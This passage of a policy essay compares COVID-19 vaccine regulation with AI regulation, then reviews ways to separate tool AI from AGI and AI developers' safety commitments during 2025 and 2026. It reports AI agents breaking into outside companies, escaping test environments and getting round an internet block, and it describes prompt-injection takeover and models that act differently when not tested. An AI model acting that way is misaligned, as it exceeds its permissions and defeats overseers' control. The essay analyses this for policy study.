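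The timing made the rule political. Moderna began its large trial on 27 July and gave the two doses four weeks apart, so even the first volunteers could not complete two months of follow-up after their second dose before 24 October. For the median follow-up to reach two months by election day, half of the 30,000 volunteers would have had to join by 6 August.

The FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in late September. The White House held it up, although two officials told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that it was only under review. On 6 October the agency published the criteria anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards* reports that the White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards. Trump called the guidance "just another political hit job" in a tweet quoted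 in Medical Xpress' *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

Trump also said that vaccine makers opposed the stricter standard. *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (Pharmaceutical Executive) reports that industry leaders denied this. The guidance was not formally binding, but Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, expected every company to follow it. His reason was that drug makers needed the public to see the agency doing its job (Mezher, 2020, *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*).

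Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was more than 90 percent effective. They applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had two months of safety data, and received it on 11 December. Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, based on the same trial. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most 11 days after the first result, though without the rule the companies might have analysed their data sooner. Even a short delay mattered, because at that winter's peak more than 3,000 Americans were dying each day. A member of the FDA's advisory committee, however, questioned whether two months was long enough.

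### Two companies stop their trials

News broke hours after the pledge that AstraZeneca had paused its trials for safety reasons, according to Law360's *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020). A British volunteer had developed symptoms of spinal cord inflammation, one of the conditions that Peter Marks, the FDA official in charge of vaccines, named when he explained the two-month rule. British researchers resumed their trial within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial on 12 October after a volunteer fell ill, and announced 11 days later that it would resume. Investigators found no clear evidence that either vaccine had caused the illness.

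AstraZeneca paused its trials before it signed the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain the pause. Trial rules written long before 2020 call for a halt when a volunteer has a serious unexplained illness, and independent experts and regulators help decide when to restart. The American trial lost nearly seven weeks while rivals carried on. Without such rules, a company racing its rivals would have been tempted to treat a single illness as a coincidence.

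The trials could still miss rare harms. In April 2021 American regulators paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual blood clot among about 6.8 million people who had received it. At that rate, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated volunteers would have had about a 2 percent chance of including even one case. Following the same volunteers for longer would hardly have helped. The regulators found the clots because they kept collecting reports after the vaccine's release, and they could stop the injections within a day.

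### Russia registers a vaccine first

President Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Sputnik V on 11 August 2020. According to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines strategies*, the state-run Gamaleya institute had tested it in two trials of 38 people each and had not started phase 3. Being first attracted customers, and *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* notes that advance orders for a billion doses were reported within days.

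Rivalry also seems to have affected how Russia reported its results. Two days after Pfizer's announcement, Sputnik V's developers claimed 92 percent efficacy based on only 20 infections, compared with Pfizer's 94. The Russian epidemiologist Vlassov (2021), in *Sputnik V and Russia’s covid-19 vaccine race*, points out the timing and says that, as far as he knows, nobody who asked for the raw data got a reply.

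Fuller results appeared in The Lancet in February 2021. Of 14,964 vaccinated people, 16 fell ill, compared with 62 of 4,902 who received a placebo, according to *A Comprehensive Review about the Molecular Structure of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. The vaccinated group's rate of illness was about one-twelfth of the placebo group's, and the developers put the efficacy at 91.6 percent. In an independent commentary reported by Thai PBS World, two British scientists wrote that critics had accused the developers of "unseemly haste", but that the outcome was clear.

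Other scientists were not convinced by Sputnik V's interim results. In *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V*, Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues (2021) point out that the developers had changed the main measure of success after the trial began, added interim analyses four days before Pfizer's announcement, and not published the full protocol. Some of the numbers were also inconsistent. The developers replied that they had given The Lancet the complete protocol and met the usual regulatory standards.

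The most suspicious figures are the efficacies for five age groups, which range only from 90.0 to 92.7 percent. Only 16 vaccinated people were infected, about three per age group on average, so one more infection in an average group would lower its efficacy by about 2.6 points, nearly as much as the whole range. In a simulation reported by Chemistry World, results this uniform would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. But Bucci and colleagues found no other major abnormality when they applied similar tests to the rest of the data. According to The Moscow Times' *Leaked Sputnik V Report Shows More Inconsistencies in Clinical Trial Data* (2024), a leaked trial report contained further discrepancies but did not cast doubt on the vaccine's overall safety or efficacy.

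Sputnik V probably worked, but that does not justify the decision to register it in August, because early results are often misleading. CureVac, a German company, also had encouraging early results, but its phase 3 trial found an efficacy of only 48 percent.

More than 70 countries authorised Sputnik V, according to Health Policy Watch, but trust in the vaccine was more limited. Clinical Trials Arena's *Russian’s Sputnik V Controversy On Raw Data* reports that the Czech regulator said it lacked the data to decide, and that Slovakia complained that its doses did not match those supplied elsewhere, though it approved them anyway. Neither the European Medicines Agency nor the WHO had authorised Sputnik V when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023. Early registration was only part of the problem, because Russia also withheld data and delivered many doses late.

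### China's limited approvals

China began more cautiously, approving one vaccine for its armed forces in the summer of 2020 and offering others to groups at high risk of infection, such as health workers and border staff. It had too few infections at home to test whether the vaccines worked, so its companies ran their large trials abroad. The review *COVID-19 vaccines* describes a vaccine from the state company Sinopharm that had emergency approval while its phase 3 trials were still under way in Peru, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates.

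| Vaccine | First official use outside trials | Trials finished by then | Efficacy in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | August 2020 | Two, with 38 people each | 91.6%, disputed |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | July 2020, limited groups | Early trials only | 79% |
| Sinovac | July 2020, limited groups | Early trials only | 51% in Brazil |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | December 2020 | Phase 3, main results | 95% |
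| Moderna | December 2020 | Phase 3, main results | About 95% |

The trials differed in their volunteers and how they defined a case, so small differences between these figures mean little. The WHO listed both Chinese vaccines for emergency use in mid-2021, and China became one of the largest exporters. Confidence in Sinovac's vaccine fell when vaccinated health workers in Indonesia and Thailand became ill. In July 2021 both countries began offering health workers an extra dose of a Western vaccine. The workers became ill because the vaccine gave modest protection, not because it was approved early, but a government that waited for phase 3 results would have known about that weakness before buying.

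### How far the comparison holds

The vaccine race partly supports Tegmark's comparison of AI with drug approval, because it shows that companies can compete at great speed while meeting a common standard, and that a government can tighten that standard during the race. But in 2020 the FDA already had the legal power to keep a vaccine off the market, decades of data on when side effects appear, and an accepted way to measure whether a vaccine works. AI regulators have no comparable record of when dangerous faults appear, and a system may behave differently once it can detect that a test is over.

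Buyers also helped to enforce the standard. Rich governments paid for most of the early doses and wanted proof. They could insist on it because they had several vaccines to choose from, and many countries without that choice bought Sputnik V despite the doubts. A company or an army that thinks only one AI developer can give it an advantage may also buy without insisting on proof.

A harmful vaccine would have hurt its maker more than its rivals. American law shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits, but the maker could still have lost sales and its reputation, while competitors would have suffered only from a general distrust of vaccines. An AGI that escaped control, even during testing, would endanger its developer's rivals and the public too. In a vaccine trial, the danger is limited to volunteers who have accepted it, and doctors can stop giving the injections.

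Public money could lower the cost of some precautions for AI developers too. Governments could pay for testing that runs alongside development, or promise to buy from every developer that meets a standard. While a vaccine maker waited for evidence, its main risk was making doses it could never sell, and a government could cover that loss. A frontier AI developer's main risk in waiting is more likely to be losing its lead, which paying for the tests would not restore.

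## Whether controllable tools can be separated from systems to be held back

Tegmark's plan first needs a way to tell tool AI from AGI, whereas everyone already agreed on what a vaccine was when the FDA set its standard for COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers and companies have suggested distinguishing the two kinds of AI by control, by a combination of properties, by design, or by measured capability, but these criteria often classify the same product differently.

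### Control, combination and design

Tegmark draws the line at whether people can control a system, which tracks the danger directly but would be hard for inspectors to apply. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, looks for three properties that are easier to observe. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre would stop companies from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of the systems that worry him least. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but has little autonomy or skill. AlphaGo,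 the program that beat the best human Go players, is extremely capable at one game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre expects that managing them will take major effort.

All three properties come in degrees, so a regulator would still have to decide where to set the limit. Aguirre would reinforce that limit with hard caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Governments could check compliance with the caps through the few companies that make specialised chips.

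Aguirre also suggests how to make control testable. He thinks people should make the key decisions themselves, and where a system acts alone, its developer should guarantee limits on what it can do. Each guarantee should include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a shutdown command always stops the program. Engineers can already prove such things for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them prove much more. Even so, a proof that the shutdown command works would not show that people would know when to use it.

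In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it or having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. A chemist could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, then decide what to do. Scientist AI could also check an AI agent, a system that acts by itself to reach a goal, by estimating the chance of harm before each action. Bengio offers the design as something safer to build, not as a legal definition of a tool. A law that used it as one would exclude self-driving cars, which Tegmark counts as tools.

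### OpenAI's rising ceiling

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed drawing the line by capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI described neither a role for government nor a penalty for companies that break the limits, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), whereas Amodei asked for binding federal law the same day.

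The company wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. To score a model, developers give it text that they kept out of its training and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

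log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

A lower score means better predictions. A model that gave one token a probability of 80 percent and the next 20 percent would score 0.92, the same as a model that gave both 40 percent. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code as the test, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores and abilities in the next table come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from the formula, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

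| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token | Abilities OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date. Perplexity is attractive because it might give warning of a dangerous ability before anyone knows which ability to test for.

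Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki conceding four weaknesses of perplexity. The most damaging for a legal limit is that it misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. During those years developers turned chatbots into agents that write and run whole programs. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that.

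Pachocki also concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving a numerator of 80 in the formula. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.64. The second would seem to have passed a limit of 0.68 that the first was far from reaching. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic's models have lower scores than OpenAI's for this reason. Developers could correct for it by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, but they would also need a common test. Microsoft could publish a comparable score, 0.819, only because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test.

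The other two weaknesses are that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

A developer could also cheat by worsening a model's score while keeping nearly all of its useful abilities. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks this would be easy. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

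### Why competition favours agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern objects that even a clear line might not hold if everyone gained by crossing it. He uses "tool" more narrowly than Tegmark does, to mean a system that gives people information and leaves any action to them.

The idea came from Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his example. Tools and agents both work out the best action, but a tool displays it and an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers could choose to build the tool. But because only this last step differs, a customer can turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a program that does whatever it recommends.

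Gwern's first argument is economic. As AI gets faster, checking its work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an assistant takes 30 minutes to write a piece of software and a programmer takes 10 minutes to review it. Dropping the review cuts the total from 40 minutes to 30. If a later model writes the software in 2 minutes, dropping the review cuts the total from 12 minutes to 2, and the company works six times as fast. The reviewer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, human choices improved the results until around 2007. After that, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

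The second argument is that agents learn better. A system that can choose what to study, try something and see the result gets more from its training than one that receives a fixed set of data. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself. If a company sells only tools, its products would therefore fall behind in intelligence as well as speed.

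*Tools want to become agents* makes the related argument that a tool may advise people to put it in charge. If someone asks it for the best plan with the resources available, the AI is itself one of those resources.

Gwern's second argument is weaker than it seems because he counts almost any choice a system makes as an action, including which part of a picture to examine more closely. A law could permit such choices and restrict only actions that affect the outside world. AlphaGo, his example of an agent outperforming a tool, is also Aguirre's example of an acceptable tool. The argument is therefore a greater problem for Bengio's line than for Tegmark's or Aguirre's, which both allow some systems to act. The economic argument is a problem for all three lines, since customers may pay for more independence and wider scope even when nobody can guarantee control.

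### What agents earned and built in 2025 and 2026

Sales have so far gone the way Gwern expected. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands, to the general public in May 2025. By December it was selling at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company, and by February 2026 at more than $2.5 billion. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. But revenue does not show how much of the demand is for less supervision. Some customers still approve each change, and they might have paid almost as much for a model that wrote equally good code but could not run it.

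*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates how much agents could be worth to an economy by modelling a world where AI only assists people and one where agents can replace workers and researchers. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ends up at least three times as large as the other. This result depends heavily on Sytsma's stated assumption that the number of people limits growth only in the economy without agents. He also assumes that the agents are safe, which is the point in dispute. Giving up agents would be worthwhile if the gain in safety and stability were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output, and anyone who sees a substantial risk of losing control might accept that trade.

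Another reason developers use agents is to build better models. Pachocki says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, and he thinks it could bring a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's perplexity scores improved sharply in 2026, but Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

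It is less clear whether a developer needs agents to reach the highest intelligence. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that later training mainly puts it to use. If so, a system without goals might keep much of that intelligence. But thezvi concludes from the same graph that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

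### Narrow products and legal limits

One reply to Gwern is that many customers don't need an agent. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that narrow tools would win commercially despite the advantages of agency. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the best-known example of a narrow system that outperforms people. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of AlphaFold's developer, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid it $82.5 million upfront. It could receive nearly $3 billion more, but only if its work leads to successful drugs.

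AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can attract a lot of money, but it serves drug companies that want a protein structure. Competition pushes towards autonomy mainly in markets where the buyer wants a whole job done, as an employer may. Aguirre thinks that people and tools together could achieve almost everything AGI promises, though he admits that some cures would take longer and considers this a real drawback.

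The other reply is that a law can change what is profitable. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. For decades, American airlines have had to put at least two pilots on every flight of a large airliner, although the autopilot does much of the flying, so no airline can undercut the others by dropping one. Inspectors can easily count pilots, but they would find it harder to tell whether a programmer had read what an AI system wrote before approving it.

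Aguirre would make autonomy more expensive by imposing strict liability on developers of systems that combine his three properties. They would have to pay for any harm the system causes, even if they were careful. More limited systems would be exempt. In a hypothetical case, an agent earns $50 million a year more than a tool but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected damages are $100 million a year, so the company does better selling the tool. But a company worth only $2 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $20 million a year and it does better selling the agent.

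Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap. It would not help with an AGI that nobody could control, because there might be no one left to make a claim, so the law would have to prohibit such a system.

### Four versions of a coding assistant

A hypothetical coding assistant shows how much the four lines differ. It runs on a general language model that programs as well as an expert, and the model stays the same throughout the example.

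1. The assistant suggests lines of code, and a programmer accepts or rejects each one.
2. It gains a memory, in which it keeps notes about the project from one session to the next.
3. It gains internet access, so it can look things up, download software and send messages.
4. It works alone for a day, then tests and releases its own code. The programmer reads a summary afterwards.

| Version | Control (Tegmark) | Combination (Aguirre) | Design (Bengio) | Perplexity limit alone (OpenAI) |
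|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggestions | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| 2. Memory | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| 3. Internet access | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| 4. A day alone | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Allowed |

The line Bengio draws excludes even the first version, because developers train ordinary language models to imitate people and please them. An assistant built to his design could estimate the probability that a change would fix a fault and consult notes from earlier sessions, but it could not send or install anything itself.

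Tegmark's line stops the third version if regulators demand a numerical guarantee. A web page can contain hidden instructions that take over the assistant, and nobody can recall a message once the assistant has sent it. The developer would struggle to put a credible number on either risk. A regulator who asked only that someone could switch the assistant off might allow the third version and stop only the fourth, which acts for hours with nobody watching.

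In Aguirre's view, the assistant is general and capable from the start, so it needs careful management from then on. It isn't highly autonomous until it works unsupervised for a day. There is no natural break between an hour and a day, so his line would need a specific limit on unsupervised time, and companies would compete to get as close to that limit as they could.

OpenAI's perplexity limit applies equally to all four versions, because they use the same underlying model and have the same score. OpenAI's other conditions might stop the fourth version if nobody could follow what the assistant had done during the day, but the company has not yet defined them.

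The company could also keep the fourth version off the market and use it to write the training software for its next model. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not cover that use.

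## AI developers: what they spend, promise and delay under competition

AI companies have mostly set their own rules for how they use unreleased models. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic said that after training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment. Frontier developers have made many promises of this kind since 2023 but disclose little about what they spend on safety.

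### Money, staff and computing power

No frontier developer publishes audited figures over time for how much of its budget, staff or computing power goes to safety, so outsiders can't tell whether that share has risen or fallen. The available figures mostly describe promises or one-off changes.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work on controlling superintelligence and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. People familiar with the team told reporters in 2024 that it never received the promised amount. Even if it had, its share of the company's total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

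Google DeepMind's AGI safety team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024. The team did not say how fast the rest of the company was growing.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October, is the most detailed source on a frontier developer's spending. The next table uses estimates from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

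| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Training, research and internal use as a share of the total | 52% | 66% |
| Safety work | No separate figure | No separate figure |

Safety work would have needed almost five times as much computing power in 2026 as a year earlier to keep its share of that research computing. Anthropic may have provided that much or more, but it doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power among different kinds of research.

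The company has been more open about staff. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by the end of November it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run models, so the transfers raised the share of technical staff working on safety, at least until the company hired replacements. But calculating the new share would require knowing how many people worked on safety before.

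Some of this work also protects Anthropic's business. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Better security makes it harder for criminals or foreign governments to steal a dangerous model. It also keeps rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, so the company would have had reason to pay for much of it even without safety concerns.

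### Time for testing

Safety work also takes time, which may be the resource developers find hardest to spare under competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months of testing for GPT-4.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time and took most of the early market.

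In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was completing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells Bloomberg's account, reports that Amodei found even this delay "painful".

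Anthropic held back a later model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, having judged it too dangerous for the public. Amodei wrote that October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by the software blog Tech Trenches. The length of Anthropic's delays therefore seems to depend on how dangerous a model looks as well as on how close its rivals are. But the company chose to describe these cases, and it has less reason to publicise a test that it cut short.

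### Promises with an exception for rivals

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies, including some from the United States and China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable and to publish how it planned to stay below that level. If its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text made no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead. However, each company set its own limit, and breaking the promise carried no penalty.

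OpenAI added an exception when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

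OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards achieve little once a similar model is available without them. This is plausible for misuse, because a criminal who can already get dangerous instructions from one company's model gains little from a second model that gives the same ones.

The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. Suppose one careless developer has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI. If a second becomes equally careless and its chance is independent of the first's, the chance that at least one loses control rises to 9.75 percent, so the second adds almost as much danger as the first.

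Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. A footnote added in 2024 already loosened that commitment. Anthropic wrote that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

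In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new policy it would hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to the news site Semafor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, this could lead to "a world that is less safe", because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

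In June the company said that a pause should be collective. By Fudan University's summary, it argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI safer, so well-resourced developers in several countries should stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. This is a sensible position in an assurance game, where restraint benefits a player only if others show it too. Tech Trenches objected that such a pledge would never have to be kept, because at least one developer would never stop.

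Both companies' exceptions let the least careful rival weaken everyone else's standard. OpenAI's exception is narrower because it requires a public announcement and safeguards that are still better than the rival's. Anthropic's new condition depends on the company's own estimate of its lead, which outsiders can hardly check while unreleased models stay secret.

### When AI agents entered other organisations' systems

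In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Most cases occurred while the companies or their contractors were testing how well the models could hack. The first four dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the last row from NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

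| Date disclosed | Developer | What its AI did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Broke into another company |
| 18 September | Google | Broke into three companies in May |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Four models left their test environments and reached outside systems |

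Similar mistakes seem to have caused more than one of these incidents. Meta said its model reached the internet because of a faulty set-up during tests by an outside firm. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access. Developers could have warned one another about such a mistake, as airlines do when a pilot misreads an approach, without revealing much about their models.

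The cases do not show whether dangerous behaviour became more frequent during 2026, because companies were running more agents and had also begun to look harder for such behaviour. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

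The Hugging Face attack also revealed a longer-running failure of supervision. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that could use what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company noticed this only after the attack.

### Employees and executives ask for a slower race

By 30 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competition, and others thought the signatories were naive about China. Critics also objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

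That last complaint overlooks that people may sincerely want a rule they would not follow alone. Many hockey players, for example, wanted helmets to be mandatory but did not wear them by choice. But this excuses a developer only from the parts of a slowdown that would really put it at a disadvantage. It can isolate its test computers properly without falling far behind its competitors.

Amodei (2026) explained his own support in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. When others first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" He changed his mind after AI began to speed up AI research considerably and a group of agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more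 capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own judgement, and he bases his account of the danger on one serious incident and several smaller ones.

He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee.
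2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, where they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting on safety. Amodei thinks some coordination on speed does need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

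### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In late September an agent in training got round a block on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models worked with outside tools. On 28 September it also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

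Anthropic suspended some hacking tests over the summer and paused the riskier environments in which it trains agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He thought the companies still lacked serious measures to prevent further incidents.

The longest delay to training came in the autumn, when Anthropic pushed back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company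 will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the launch of some finished models because its safeguards against misuse were too weak.

Both companies kept releasing products in the meantime. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and in the same week as OpenAI's second pause. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 while its own pretraining run was postponed and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was, when last reported, still shelved.

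### Did visible danger make rivals more careful?

The companies saw a danger, several of their leaders said publicly that they shared it, and two of the closest rivals slowed part of their work within a few months of each other. This is roughly what we would expect from Tegmark's claim. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Nuclear power companies drew the same lesson from Three Mile Island.

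OpenAI's pauses are only modest evidence of this change. An AI that breaks into other companies is a defective product, and its maker would have had to fix it even if it had no rivals and no fear of losing control of AGI. Anthropic's pretraining delay is stronger evidence, because the company says it acted before anything had gone wrong with that model.

The delay may also have hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. In the prospectus, the company warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

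Rivals' troubles may have made that delay easier to accept. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that OpenAI had also lost several weeks to safety problems that autumn. He thinks Chinese developers were falling behind too, because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic slowed down when it risked losing less ground to its rivals. That would fit an assurance game, but it would not show that Anthropic would hold back while a close rival was racing ahead.

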